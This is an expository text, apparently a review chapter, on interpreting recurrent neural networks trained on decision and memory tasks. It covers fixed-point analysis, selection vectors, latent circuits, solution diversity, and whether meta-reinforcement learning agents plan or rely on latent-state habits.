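- **Behaviour.** They doubled the delay in delayed discrimination and the trial length in the other tasks, and took the standard deviation of the error across networks.
- **Dynamics.** For each network, they fitted a matrix A that predicts the next step of its activity from recent steps. The distance between two networks is the smallest value of ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖ over all rotations and reflections C, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They averaged this over all pairs.
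- **Weights.** They took the same kind of distance between the recurrent weight matrices, but allowed only reorderings of the units.

The two layouts of the two-trace learner show how the dynamical and weight measures can disagree. Their recurrent matrices are [[0.7, 0], [0, 0.2]] and [[0.45, 0.25], [0.25, 0.45]]. If A were the recurrent matrix, the dynamical distance would be zero, because a 45-degree rotation turns one matrix into the other. Reordering the units cannot make the matrices match, and the weight distance is 0.5.

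To check the dynamical measure, the researchers split a single network's activity into two halves and compared them. The distances between halves were about a tenth of those between separately trained networks, so the differences between networks were well above noise.

They then varied four factors. The first was task difficulty, which they raised mainly by adding independent channels, so that a network had to do several copies of a task at once. The second was feature learning, the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity. At one extreme, called lazy learning, the weights barely change and the network relies on the random patterns it started with. The other two factors were the number of units and structural regularisation, a penalty that simplifies the weight matrix or pushes many of the weights close to zero.

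| Factor increased | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in error on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Network size | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Structural regularisation | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on trained trials, but their errors on longer trials varied more from network to network. The average error on longer trials also rose in three of the four tasks, which suggests that the networks had adapted too closely to the trained durations.

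Huang and colleagues used a special scaling of the weights and learning rate when they tested the effect of size, to keep feature learning roughly constant as the networks grew. Without this scaling, wider networks usually learn more lazily, which can make their dynamics more varied, so simply training a bigger network may not bring the same benefit.

The increase in weight variation is harder to interpret because the weight measure corrects for reordering the units but not for flipping their signs. It can therefore show a difference between equivalent tanh networks, and this difference grows with the size of their weights. Harder tasks also moved the weights further from their starting values, so some of the increase may reflect larger weights rather than greater variety in what the networks compute.

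Delayed discrimination is the only decision task of the four. Huang and colleagues also made it harder by lengthening the delay and by asking for the size of the difference as well as its sign. Both changes made the networks' dynamics and behaviour more alike and their weights less alike, as adding channels did. But none of the four tasks requires a network to learn from rewards which option is better, as a bandit task does. The researchers trained every network on correct answers, and they tested gated networks only by varying task complexity in sine generation. The table is therefore a reasonable starting point for delayed perceptual decisions, but much less secure for reward learning.

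### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

The effect of task complexity bears on the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins (2021) proposed in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. According to this principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a hard task are more likely to resemble each other. This would help explain why artificial networks sometimes come to resemble brains despite their different materials and learning rules.

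The first part follows logically if the harder task includes the easier one. Anything that solves both A and B also solves A, so adding B can only remove solutions. The second part doesn't follow, because removing solutions can leave the rest farther apart on average. Solutions at 0, 5 and 10 on a line are 6.7 apart on average, but if a harder version of the task rules out the middle one, the remaining two are 10 apart. The logical argument also doesn't apply to two unrelated tasks. Turner and colleagues point out that a complex task might constrain a network more or might allow more ways to solve the task.

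Huang and colleagues say their findings validate the principle. The results for dynamics support it, including those from networks trained to predict a chaotic system, but the weights showed the opposite trend and static geometry showed no consistent trend. Adding channels or lengthening a delay also leaves the basic computation much the same, so these experiments don't show what happens when a harder task allows a new kind of algorithm. An average distance also can't distinguish one loose group of networks from two tight ones. For delayed discrimination, the average alone would not reveal whether a harder version of the task had eliminated the limit cycles that Turner and colleagues found.

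In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved that if the activity of two feedforward networks matches up to a linear transformation at two successive layers, the individual units actually used for the task must also match, apart from their order and scale. The guaranteed share of matching units in a layer is m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number that a network of that design needs to do the task. If a task needs 8 units and the layer has 128, the guarantee covers only 6% of them. They also proved that a match at the last layer almost always implies a match at the earlier ones, provided the networks are minimal, which roughly means that they have no redundant units.

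Yamins and Nayebi expect these ideas to extend to recurrent networks, but minimality is hard to achieve there because networks trained on laboratory tasks tend to have many spare units. They attribute the growing weight differences in Huang and colleagues' results to reordered, rescaled and redundant units. Reordering can't explain the differences, since the weight measure already corrects for it, but redundancy could.

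They also recommend that neuroscientists use harder, more natural tasks, which should leave less room for solutions that no brain uses. Many decision tasks are simple instead. The two-armed bandit, for example, is deliberately simple so that a few equations can describe the behaviour. If harder tasks do rule out more of these solutions, that simplicity makes it harder to infer an animal's mechanism from a task-trained network.

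### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Trained networks can also learn the same mechanism because they share a training method. Gradient-based training tends to find simple solutions with small weights, so a hundred networks might all learn one mechanism even if the task permits many others.

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for these missing solutions by penalising each new network for similarity to the earlier ones, a method they call iterative neural similarity deflation. They first train a reference network in the usual way. They then train a second network with an extra loss term, which increases the more accurately the reference network's activity can be linearly predicted from the second network's. A third network is penalised for similarity to each of the first two, and so on. The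 comparison leaves out the part of the activity that drives the output, because two networks that both give the right answers have to share that part.

The penalty measures how well the new network predicts the reference. If it measured the reverse, training could lower the penalty by keeping the old solution and adding irrelevant activity, most of which the reference could not predict. Adding that activity would not do much to lower the actual penalty, because the copy of the old solution would still predict the reference well.

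Qian and Pehlevan applied the method to three tasks on which ordinary networks learn similar solutions. In context-dependent integration, all 40 ordinary networks stored the running total along lines of fixed points, one line for each context. The penalised networks used oscillations instead, and a linear decoder recovered the context less accurately from their activity. In the flip-flop task, the first penalised network had no stable fixed points for the remembered combinations. The second had fixed points at the corners of the cube, but they were unstable. Both networks made small errors in their output. The third task requires a network to remember an angle across a delay. Ordinary networks held the angle on a ring of fixed points, while the first penalised network held it in rotating activity.

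The penalised networks still have fixed points, but don't use them to store memories. Ordinary networks usually did better under the training conditions, but the penalised networks sometimes did better under unusual ones. On the angle task with high noise and a long delay, the first penalised network did much better than ordinary networks, though it did much worse when the delay was short. On context-dependent integration, the second penalised network did moderately better in high noise. The tests compare only two alternatives per task with a population of ordinary networks, so they show that other solutions exist but not how common they are.

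Some of the alternative solutions may be unrealistic, because in recordings from animals doing context-dependent tasks, linear decoders recover the task variables steadily, as they do in the ordinary networks. Qian and Pehlevan argue that unrealistic solutions are still useful because they let researchers ask when and why the simple solution matches biology.

### How efficiency and robustness select a memory mechanism

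If a task permits several mechanisms, other pressures may decide which one a brain uses. *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) analysed three such pressures in a task much like the one-unit example. A linear network receives a brief pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ. Its output at other times does not matter.

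If the aim is to keep the weights small, the best network for all but short delays holds the pulse in a single pattern of activity that barely decays. Ordinary training from small weights produces much the same solution. Keeping activity low favours a very different mechanism, in which a faint signal grows as it passes along a chain of patterns and reaches full size at the readout just as the delay ends. With N units, the total activity for a pulse of typical size is at least τ/N, and a suitable chain comes within a constant factor of that limit. Longer chains therefore need less activity but larger weights.

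They are also more sensitive to noise. Let x(t) be the state at time t after a pulse of size 1, and let q(t) list how much a small push to each unit at that time would change the final output. The network is linear and receives no further input, so the final output is the sum of each unit's state multiplied by its sensitivity:

q(t) · x(t) = 1 at every moment of the delay

If the state is small, the sensitivities have to be large. Let E_x be the total squared activity over time and E_q the total squared sensitivity. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives:

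E_x E_q ≥ τ²

With a delay of 5, a network with an activity cost of 5 has a sensitivity cost of at least 5, whatever its weights. Cutting the activity cost to 1 raises that minimum to 25.

The exact bound does not apply to nonlinear networks, but tanh networks trained to remember one of two signs showed a similar trade-off. When the penalty on weights was strong, they stored each sign at a stable fixed point. As the researchers weakened the weight penalty relative to the penalty on activity, those fixed points disappeared, and the networks relied instead on precisely timed bursts of activity.

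Qian and Pehlevan then compared networks with recordings from a motor area of the mouse cortex. The mice received a cue to go left or right, waited through a delay and responded after a go signal. The researchers trained networks to reproduce only the component of the recorded activity that distinguished left from right, and held out the response period. Networks that strongly favoured small weights predicted that period poorly because their output did not decay, and those that strongly favoured low activity did so because their output decayed too soon. Networks with an intermediate balance predicted it better. Only networks trained with noise held their choice when the go signal came late or not at all, as the mice's cortex does.

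The intermediate networks also shared this area's sensitivity to small patterns of activity. These patterns account for little of the variance, and an analyst might discard them, but perturbing them could flip the choice. A network trained only to minimise its error and keep its weights small would have been a misleading model of this area, even if many copies of it agreed. However, the evidence comes from one brain area and one simple memory, and the networks were trained to reproduce some of the recorded activity. It is also unclear how a brain would learn such amplifying connections, whereas gradual synaptic decay would be enough to keep weights small.

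## Reading a network as a dynamical system

Fixed points and limit cycles come from dynamical systems theory, which studies how a state changes under a fixed rule. A trained network applies such a rule, so an analyst can ask where its state goes under constant input and how fast it gets there. The number of fixed points, their stability and their eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of coordinates, unlike the activity of single units or the values of weights.

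### Finding fixed points and memory times

David Sussillo and Omri Barak set out the standard method in *Opening the black box* (2013). The analyst holds the input constant and writes F(h) for the state that follows h under that input. A fixed point is a state with F(h) = h, and the way to find one is to minimise

q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖²

which is half the squared length of the network's next step. The weights stay as they are while the search adjusts h, usually starting from many states that the network visited during the task. If q reaches zero, h is a fixed point. If the search ends at a small positive value, h is a slow point instead.

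The next step is to linearise the network near the fixed point, where one update turns a small displacement d into roughly Jd. The matrix J (the Jacobian) holds the slopes of F at that point. In a plain tanh network, J is the recurrent matrix W with each row i multiplied by 1 − hᵢ². A unit whose output is near 1 or −1 therefore hardly responds to small changes.

When an eigenvalue λ of J is smaller than 1 in size, a displacement along its eigenvector shrinks to about 37% of its original size in −1/ln|λ| steps, which is the memory time. In the two-trace learner, the reward trace has an eigenvalue of 0.7 and a memory time of about 2.8 trials, while the choice trace has an eigenvalue of 0.2 and a memory time of about 0.6 trials. An eigenvalue larger than 1 in size means that the state moves away from the fixed point, and a complex pair means that it spirals. Many papers write networks in continuous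 time, where the equation gives the rate of change instead of the next state. An eigenvalue of zero there corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1 here, and negative eigenvalues mean decay.

If every eigenvalue has magnitude less than 1, the fixed point is a point attractor. A single unit with the update h ← tanh(1.5h) has two point attractors, at about 0.86 and −0.86, where the slope is 0.39. It also has a fixed point at 0, where the slope is 1.5 and the state moves away. The unit can store a plus or minus sign indefinitely, even though the memory time at each attractor is only about one step. This is possible because the eigenvalue determines how quickly a small displacement from the attractor decays, not how long the state stays near the attractor.

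To remember a quantity such as a running total of clicks, a network needs a line attractor, which is a line of fixed points. The eigenvalue along the line is 1, so the state stays wherever an input leaves it, while displacements off the line die away. Trained networks usually approximate this with a chain of closely spaced fixed or slow points with an eigenvalue near 1. An eigenvalue of 0.99 gives a memory time of about 100 steps, which is enough if the trial lasts 20 steps.

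### The phase portrait of a two-choice learner

Each of the four possible inputs in a two-armed bandit task has its own fixed points. Ji-An and colleagues plot them all on one graph, the phase portrait. The horizontal axis is the logit L before a trial, and the vertical axis is the change in the logit, ΔL. Each input has its own curve, which crosses zero at that input's fixed points. The slope of the curve at a fixed point is the eigenvalue minus 1, so a gentle downward slope means an attractor with a long memory.

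The reward trace on its own makes a simple example. With v ← 0.7v + 0.3sr and L = 3v, where L is the logit of choosing left, the portrait consists of straight lines:

- rewarded left choice: ΔL = −0.3L + 0.9, with a fixed point at 3
- rewarded right choice: ΔL = −0.3L − 0.9, with a fixed point at −3
- unrewarded choice of either side: ΔL = −0.3L, with a fixed point at 0

If a learner keeps winning on the left, its logit L approaches 3, which is a 95% chance of choosing left. If it keeps losing, it drifts back to indifference, whichever side it chooses. Surprising rewards have the largest effect. A rewarded left choice adds 1.8 to L if L was −3, but 0.3 if L was 2.

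A Bayesian learner in the reversal task has a different portrait. Suppose it chooses each side with the probability that this side is currently the better one, and that it assumes reward probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and a 2% chance of a swap per trial. It treats no reward on one side like a reward on the other, so the four inputs give only two curves, with attractors at about 3.3 and −3.3 and none at indifference. If both learners start with a logit of 2, a moderate preference for the left, they change as follows:

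| Choice and outcome | ΔL of the reward trace | ΔL of the Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|
| Left, rewarded | +0.30 | +0.55 |
| Left, unrewarded | −0.60 | −0.90 |
| Right, rewarded | −1.50 | −0.90 |
| Right, unrewarded | −0.60 | +0.55 |

The Bayesian and reward-trace learners differ most clearly after an unrewarded right choice, which moves them in opposite directions. The Bayesian curves also bend. At a logit of −3, a rewarded left choice moves the Bayesian learner by only about 1.0, compared with 1.8 for the reward trace, because its strong prior implies that the reward was probably due to luck.

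The graph assumes that the logit is the learner's whole state, which is no longer true once the choice trace is put back. If the two-trace learner starts with no history and makes one rewarded left choice, its logit is 1.7, and a second rewarded left choice adds 0.79. After a long run of rewarded left choices and then one unrewarded right choice, its logit is similar, at 1.5, but a rewarded left choice adds 1.55. On a portrait, this difference appears as scatter around the curve, which indicates that a second variable affects the update.

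Ji-An and colleagues found such scatter in a network they had trained to earn reward in the two-stage task. Earlier work had taken such agents' tendency to repeat choices as a sign of model-based learning, but the portrait looked much more like a Bayesian learner's. The network had several parallel curves instead of the single curve of an exact Bayesian learner, because its state still held traces of earlier inputs.

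### Storing the relevant evidence on a line

Context-dependent decisions are the main case in which researchers have used fixed points to explain both a network and a brain. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, showed two macaques a cloud of coloured, moving dots for 750 milliseconds. The animals looked at one of two targets to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue. The strength of the motion and colour evidence varied from trial to trial.

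The researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, each of which mixes the activity of several neurons, in and around a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements. They recorded most of these in separate sessions and pooled their average responses into one population. They then used regression to find a direction in the space of activity for each of choice, motion, colour and context.

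As evidence came in, the population's activity moved along the choice direction. Motion and colour also pushed it in other directions, almost as strongly when they were irrelevant as when they were relevant. Strong motion that the animal had to ignore deflected the activity more than moderate motion that it had to use, yet barely affected its choices. This is hard to reconcile with a filter that removes irrelevant evidence before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. The exception was one monkey's colour signal, which resembled the choice signal too closely to rule out such a filter.

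Mante and colleagues then trained a network on noisy motion and colour inputs and a context cue, giving it only the correct final answer as a target. They searched for fixed points in each context with the motion and colour inputs switched off. In both contexts, the points formed an approximate line attractor along the choice direction, with a point attractor at each end, one for each choice. The position of the network's state along the line was its running total of evidence.

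A line attractor explains how the network retains the total, but not why only the relevant evidence changes it. To study this selection, the researchers set the network at a fixed point, gave it a 1-millisecond pulse of motion and let it settle. The pulse initially moved the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. As the state fell back to the line, it moved further in the same direction in the motion context but returned to its starting point in the colour context.

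Two linear units are enough to reproduce this. Let the first number in the state be the position along the line and the second the displacement off it. A motion pulse adds (0.5, 1) and a colour pulse adds (0.5, −1). The recurrent matrix depends on the context:

motion context: [[1, 0.25], [0, 0.5]]

colour context: [[1, −0.25], [0, 0.5]]

In the motion context, a motion pulse takes the state through (0.5, 1), (0.75, 0.5) and (0.875, 0.25) towards (1, 0). In the colour context, the same pulse takes it through (0.5, 1), (0.25, 0.5) and (0.125, 0.25) back towards (0, 0). The two contexts have the opposite effects on a colour pulse. Both matrices have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.5, so an analyst who looked only at memory times would find no difference between the contexts. They differ in the one-way coupling from the second unit to the first.

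The final position on the line is the dot product of the pulse with a selection vector s, which here is (1, 0.5) in the motion context and (1, −0.5) in the colour context. The vector s is the left eigenvector of the recurrent matrix for the eigenvalue 1, and the line runs along the right eigenvector. In the network of Mante and colleagues, the selection vector was parallel to the relevant input and perpendicular to the irrelevant one at every fixed point on the line.

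The line was less essential than the selection vector. A version trained without internal noise and only on strong evidence had to accumulate little evidence, and it developed a saddle point between two attractors instead of a line. Another version, trained to reproduce a growing urgency to decide, had a single attractor in each context and a curve of slow points. The selection vector worked the same way in both. The main network did not match the monkeys perfectly, though. In the monkeys, the sideways push of motion and colour faded before the dots disappeared, whereas in the network it lasted as long as the input did.

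### A circuit that suppresses the irrelevant input

Fixed points and selection vectors describe how activity flows, without identifying the connections responsible. Latent circuit inference, the method behind the eight-node circuit of Langdon and Engel, tries to recover both. It approximates the activity y of a large network as y = Qx, where x is the activity of a small circuit and each column of Q is the pattern in the large network that corresponds to one node. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The circuit has dynamics of its own:

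dx/dt = −x + f(wx + w_in u)

Here u is the task input, w holds the connections between nodes, w_in holds the input weights, and f sets negative values to zero. A readout of x also has to produce the network's choices. The fitting procedure adjusts Q and the circuit's weights together until they reproduce the large network's activity and output.

If the fit is exact and the large network has the same type of unit as the small circuit, the large network's recurrent matrix W satisfies QᵀWQ = w. The small circuit is then a structure present in the large network's connections. Researchers can check this against W because the fitting procedure uses only activity. In Langdon and Engel's main example, the two sides of the equation had a correlation of 0.89.

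They repeated the analysis on 200 networks with different starting weights, fitting 100 circuits to each network and keeping the ten best. The ten circuits for one network were nearly identical, with a mean correlation of 0.98. Circuits from different networks varied about four times as much and formed three clusters. Most circuits fell in one cluster and were symmetric between the two contexts and the two responses. In the other two clusters, some stimulus nodes received stronger inhibition, but their stronger self-excitation compensated for it. All three clusters shared one mechanism, in which the context nodes inhibited the irrelevant stimulus.

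This principle appears to contradict Mante and colleagues, but the circuit model showed clear suppression in their monkey recordings, where regression had shown little. The circuit's subspace held 11% of the variance in one monkey and 7% in the other. Fitting the model without any connections between its nodes gave directions that showed less suppression and held about 1%. The circuit-model paper also reports a selection vector in its own networks, and concludes that it is a local linear description of the inhibitory mechanism. The two accounts may therefore be compatible, although even the better subspace leaves about nine-tenths of the recorded variance unexplained.

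### Different mechanisms in different rats

All of this assumes there is one mechanism to find. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, tested whether individual rats solve the same task differently. The rats heard 1.3 seconds of sound pulses, 40 per second, each from the left or right and at a high or low pitch. In some blocks of trials, a rat had to turn to the side with more pulses. In others, it had to ignore location and turn right if most pulses were high or left if most were low.

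The mathematics starts from the dot product. If i is the direction in which a pulse pushes the activity, its final effect on the choice is s · i, and this must be larger when the pulse is relevant. The difference between the contexts splits exactly into two terms:

s_rel · i_rel − s_irr · i_irr = Δs · ī + s̄ · Δi

Δ stands for the difference between the contexts and a bar for their average. Context can therefore change the selection vector or the input, and a change in the input can point along the line or across it. The two-unit network can show all three cases. Let a relevant pulse always be (0.5, 1), with a selection vector of (1, 0.5), and change one thing when the pulse is irrelevant:

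| What the context changes | Irrelevant pulse | Selection vector | Gap between contexts at once | After one step | After settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | (0.5, 1) | (1, −0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Input, across the line | (0.5, −1) | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Input, along the line | (−0.5, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gap is the difference between a relevant and an irrelevant pulse in position along the line. All three networks ignore the irrelevant pulse in the end, and so would many mixtures of them. One such mixture would filter the pulse out completely, which would count here as half a change along the line and half a change across it.

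Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks in the usual way, and most relied mainly on the selection vector. But the researchers could also construct networks with any mixture of mechanisms, and all of these produced population trajectories like those of the rats and monkeys. This considerably weakens the argument from 2013. The network did resemble the monkeys, but networks with other mechanisms, which ordinary training didn't happen to produce, would have resembled them just as well.

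There was also a technical reason for the earlier conclusion. Mante and colleagues linearised the network in terms of each unit's activation before the nonlinearity. In those coordinates a stimulus pushes the state in the same direction in both contexts, so any effect of context has to appear as a change in the selection vector. In the equations of *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, a stimulus with input weights I pushes the firing rates, which come after the nonlinearity, along GI, where G contains each unit's sensitivity at the slow point. Context can change GI by moving a unit to a flatter part of its response curve. The same network can therefore seem to change its recurrent dynamics when described by activations and its input when described by firing rates. This may also explain part of the disagreement over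 suppression, since inhibiting a stimulus node lowers its sensitivity.

Responses to single pulses can partly distinguish the mechanisms, whereas population averages cannot. Only a change along the line separates the contexts immediately after a pulse. Pagan and colleagues recorded 3,495 neurons in two frontal areas of seven rats and estimated how the gap between contexts grew after a pulse. The gap appeared almost immediately in some cases and gradually in others. Even within one rat, the result for location did not predict the result for pitch.

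The theory also predicts that if the gap takes time to grow, a pulse just before the decision will affect the choice about equally whether or not it is relevant. If the gap is immediate, context will change the effect of late pulses as much as that of early ones. The researchers measured the neural effect with pulses from the first half of the sound and the behavioural effect with pulses from the second half. The two measures had a correlation of −0.73, with the sign the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the differences between animals are more than measurement noise, though it rests on seven rats with two features each, and the correlation for either feature alone was only marginally significant.

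The pulse method cannot yet distinguish a change in the selection vector from a change of input across the line, because both take time to act. The monkey data are similarly ambiguous. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted linear dynamical models to prefrontal recordings. A model whose recurrent dynamics changed with context fit the recordings as well as one in which context slightly altered the inputs. The claim that evidence is stored along a line-like direction is therefore better supported than any single account of how context selects that evidence.

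### Networks that imitate a hidden Markov model

In the tasks discussed so far, an input drives the network towards an answer. Animals also switch between activities with no obvious trigger, and researchers often describe this switching with a hidden Markov model. The model is always in one of a few hidden states, jumps between them at random, and produces visible outputs with probabilities that depend on the current state. A recurrent network has a continuous state and updates it deterministically, so it seems a poor match for a hidden Markov model.

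In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained plain recurrent networks to imitate hidden Markov models, with random noise as the only input. The targets were chains of two to five hidden states, a model with three fully connected states, and a ring of four states. The loss compared whole distributions of output sequences, since no single sequence is correct. The trained networks reproduced how often each output occurred and how often one output followed another.

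With the noise switched off, the networks had just one fixed point, and every starting state led to it. The hidden states were therefore not separate point attractors that noise knocked the network between. Noise pushed the activity outwards and the recurrent connections pulled it back, so the activity went round a loop in one direction. It stayed in some regions of the loop, typically for more than eight steps, and crossed between them in one or two.

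The researchers traced the crossings to particular units in a 150-unit network that imitated a two-state model. Two large groups, about 70 units in all, accumulated noise, and each group excited one set of three "kick neurons". The kick neurons stayed silent until the accumulated noise took them over their threshold, then drove the network's state into the next region. Silencing them, or removing the noise that reached them through the large groups, kept the network in its current region. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the network overshoot. Similar interventions on units outside the large groups left the switching intact, so the effect was not just general damage.

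The number of slow regions did not always match the number of hidden states. Networks that imitated longer chains produced the intermediate output probabilities by changing how the readout was aligned with the loop, without adding regions to it. Counting the regions would therefore have given the wrong number of hidden states, even though the networks' output had the right statistics.

### Where the method stops working

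Torre and colleagues found that standard linearisation offered limited insight into these networks, because the only fixed point belonged to a condition in which the network wasn't doing its task. They had to run many short, noisy simulations starting from each part of the state space instead. Most learning tasks have a milder form of this problem because their inputs keep changing. Five rewarded left choices in a row bring the reward trace 83% of the way from indifference to its fixed point, but if left is rewarded 70% of the time, only 17% of runs of five left choices are rewarded throughout. The fixed points show which way each outcome pushes the learner, but the learner may spend little time near any of them.

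One alternative is to track how each input moves the network's state and compare these movements with those of a known model. Schwarcz, Bauer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference*, using a task in which an unsafe state turns safe at an unpredictable moment. Acting earns a reward only in the safe state. The safe state always gives "go" signals, while the unsafe state gives a mix of "no-go" and misleading "go" signals. The rate of misleading signals occasionally changes without notice, so the network has to estimate both this rate and whether the state is safe.

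After a "no-go" signal, a Bayesian learner in this task raises its estimate of the rate of misleading signals, because the signal proves that the state is still unsafe and that any "go" signals just before it were misleading. A simple running average of "go" signals would fall. In networks of 100 gated units trained by reward, the component of activity that tracked the rate rose, like the Bayesian learner's estimate. This is more convincing than decoding the rate from the activity would have been, because Schwarcz and colleagues could also decode the Bayesian estimate, with an R² of 0.91, from networks that had random, untrained recurrent weights and did the task badly.

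High-dimensional networks bring further problems. A search that starts from visited states can miss fixed points elsewhere, and in a fifty-unit network each fixed point found has fifty eigenvalues. Phase portraits also become crowded, because a bandit with four options and rewards anywhere from 0 to 100 would need a curve for every possible reward on every option. Ji-An and colleagues suggest summarising each input by the preference it would produce if repeated forever, but that discards the shape of the curve. Some networks also store memories away from fixed points, for example in an oscillation.

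Even a complete description of the dynamics can leave it unclear which psychological process is at work. The equation ΔL = −0.3L + 0.9sr exactly describes both the reward trace, a fading tally of recent rewards, and the forgetting Q-learner in Katahira's example, with α = 0.3 and β = 3. The Q-learner compares every outcome with an expected reward, while the tally involves no expectations. No sequence of choices could distinguish the two, so deciding between them would take other evidence, such as a recorded brain signal that behaves like a prediction error.

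## Why solving a task well need not mean solving it as people or animals do

A network trained only to earn reward may behave like an animal. Inferring that the two share a mechanism assumes that evolution and learning have adapted brains to do such tasks well, within limits such as noisy senses and imperfect memory. If only a few mechanisms do well within those limits, training a network on the same task should find one that brains also use.

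It can be wrong to infer from a network's good performance that it solves a task as people or animals do. Animals may be poorly adapted to a laboratory task. Training can produce different mechanisms from different starting weights, and the network may not have the limits that shape an animal's strategy. The evidence of similarity may also be too weak, because different strategies can produce the same pattern in the data, as happened with a well-known agent trained on the two-stage task.

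### An agent that learns with frozen weights

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed that dopamine, which carries a prediction-error signal in the brain, slowly trains the prefrontal cortex to run its own learning algorithm. They modelled the prefrontal cortex as a recurrent network and trained it by meta-reinforcement learning, in which reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights over a long series of related problems. They then froze the weights, so any further adaptation to a new problem had to come from changes in the network's hidden state.

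The learning algorithm inside a network can differ greatly from the one used to train the network. In a bandit task whose reward probabilities were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile, the training algorithm had a learning rate of 0.00005. The trained network's choices implied learning rates orders of magnitude higher, and these rose further in volatile periods, as they do in people.

For the two-stage task, Wang and colleagues trained a network of 48 gated units on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each. Common transitions had a probability of 0.8. The better second-stage state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the worse with probability 0.1, and these reward probabilities had a 2.5% chance of swapping on each trial. In all eight training runs, the network, with its weights frozen, tended to repeat its first choice if a common transition had led to a reward, and to switch if a rare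 transition had. Rats show the same pattern in how often they repeat a choice after each kind of trial (their stay probabilities).

The agent also outputs an estimate of future reward, so the researchers could calculate its prediction errors directly. In one trained network, these correlated closely with the prediction errors of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89). They were essentially uncorrelated with the part of a model-free algorithm's errors that the model-based errors did not explain. Wang and colleagues called the behaviour model-based, and suggested that model-based learning in the prefrontal cortex might arise from model-free training by dopamine. Their employer, DeepMind (2018), presented the theory as consistent with what is known about both dopamine and the prefrontal cortex.

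However, the model-based algorithm in this comparison was unusual in that it tracked the probability that the first second-stage state was currently the better one, rather than a running value for each state. It updated this belief by Bayesian inference, using the task's true structure. Any agent that tracked the same belief would produce the same prediction errors at the second stage, whether or not it planned its first choice. The high correlation therefore could not show that the agent was planning.

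### Behavioural signatures that several strategies share

Stay probabilities have a similar weakness, as Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had shown by simulating agents with known strategies. Suppose an agent chooses A1, reaches S2 by a rare transition and finds a reward. Several strategies then favour a switch to A2, but only one of them uses the transition probabilities to plan:

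| Strategy | What the agent carries forward | Effect of the reward in S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | A value for each second-stage state | S2 gains value, and so does A2, which usually leads there |
| Reward-as-cue | A learned response to each combination of last state and outcome | "Reward in S2" is a cue to choose A2 |
| Latent-state | The probability that S2 is the better state | The probability rises, and the learned response to it is A2 |

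The latent-state agent is the same as the Bayesian learner. Like the reward-as-cue agent, it has a fixed habit of choosing A2 when the evidence favours S2. This habit works as long as A2 usually leads to S2.

Even a plain model-free learner, which leans towards repeating A1 after this trial, can appear to be model-based, because the type of trial is correlated with the choice that led to it. In the 80/20 version of the task, suppose an agent is equally likely to choose the better and the worse first-stage option. It will have chosen the better option in 80% of rewarded trials with a common transition (0.64 against 0.16), but in only 20% of rewarded trials with a rare transition (0.04 against 0.16). When a model-free learner picks the worse option, it tends to have a weaker preference for it, so it is less likely to repeat that choice on the next trial. Reward strengthens the choice by the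 same rule after either transition, so the difference in repetition comes from the preferences the learner had before the reward.

Akam and colleagues confirmed that a regression can correct for this effect by including, as a predictor, whether each choice was the better one. Wang and colleagues also analysed the previous five trials, which ruled out the plain model-free explanation for their agent. Neither analysis rules out a latent-state agent, whose choices closely resemble those of a model-based learner.

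Training for reward doesn't necessarily favour planning either. In the simulations of Akam and colleagues, both habit-based agents earned more than the plain model-free learner in the 80/20 version, so training could well lead a network to learn such a habit. In the original human version, the best model-free agent earned rewards on 55.8% of trials and the best model-based agent on 55.7%, a difference well within chance. The simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also showed no gain from planning in that version, so if people plan there, the reward available in the task can't explain why.

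A better test is to change the transitions. An agent that always knew the better second-stage state and had the right habit would earn a reward on 68% of trials in the 80/20 version. If the transitions swapped and the habit stayed the same, that would fall to 32%, while a planner could learn the new transitions and recover. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* gives this as a reason for including such swaps in its mouse task.

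### What the agent had learned

In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) trained networks on the two-stage task and fitted models from several families to their choices. Model-based and latent-state models fit best overall, but only the latent-state models matched the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial. Longer training brought the networks' dynamics closer to the latent-state form.

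Bayesian and model-based learners differ in what they do after an unrewarded trial. Suppose an agent in the task used by Wang and colleagues believes with probability 0.7 that S1 is the better state, then visits S2 and gets nothing. A Bayesian learner raises its belief in S1 to about 0.93, because the lack of a reward in S2 is evidence that S1 is better. The simplest model-based learner stores only the value of S1 and treats the value of S2 as its negative. An unrewarded visit to either state moves both values towards zero, so this learner favours A1 less than before. A model-based learner with separate values for the two states would favour A1 more, as the Bayesian does, but the size of the change would depend only on the value of S2.

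Ji-An and colleagues found that their agent's phase portrait looked like a Bayesian learner's, apart from traces of earlier inputs. It did not resemble the phase portraits of model-based learners with one or two variables, even after the researchers fitted those models to the agent's choices. Before training converged, the agent's internal representations did not resemble any known cognitive model.

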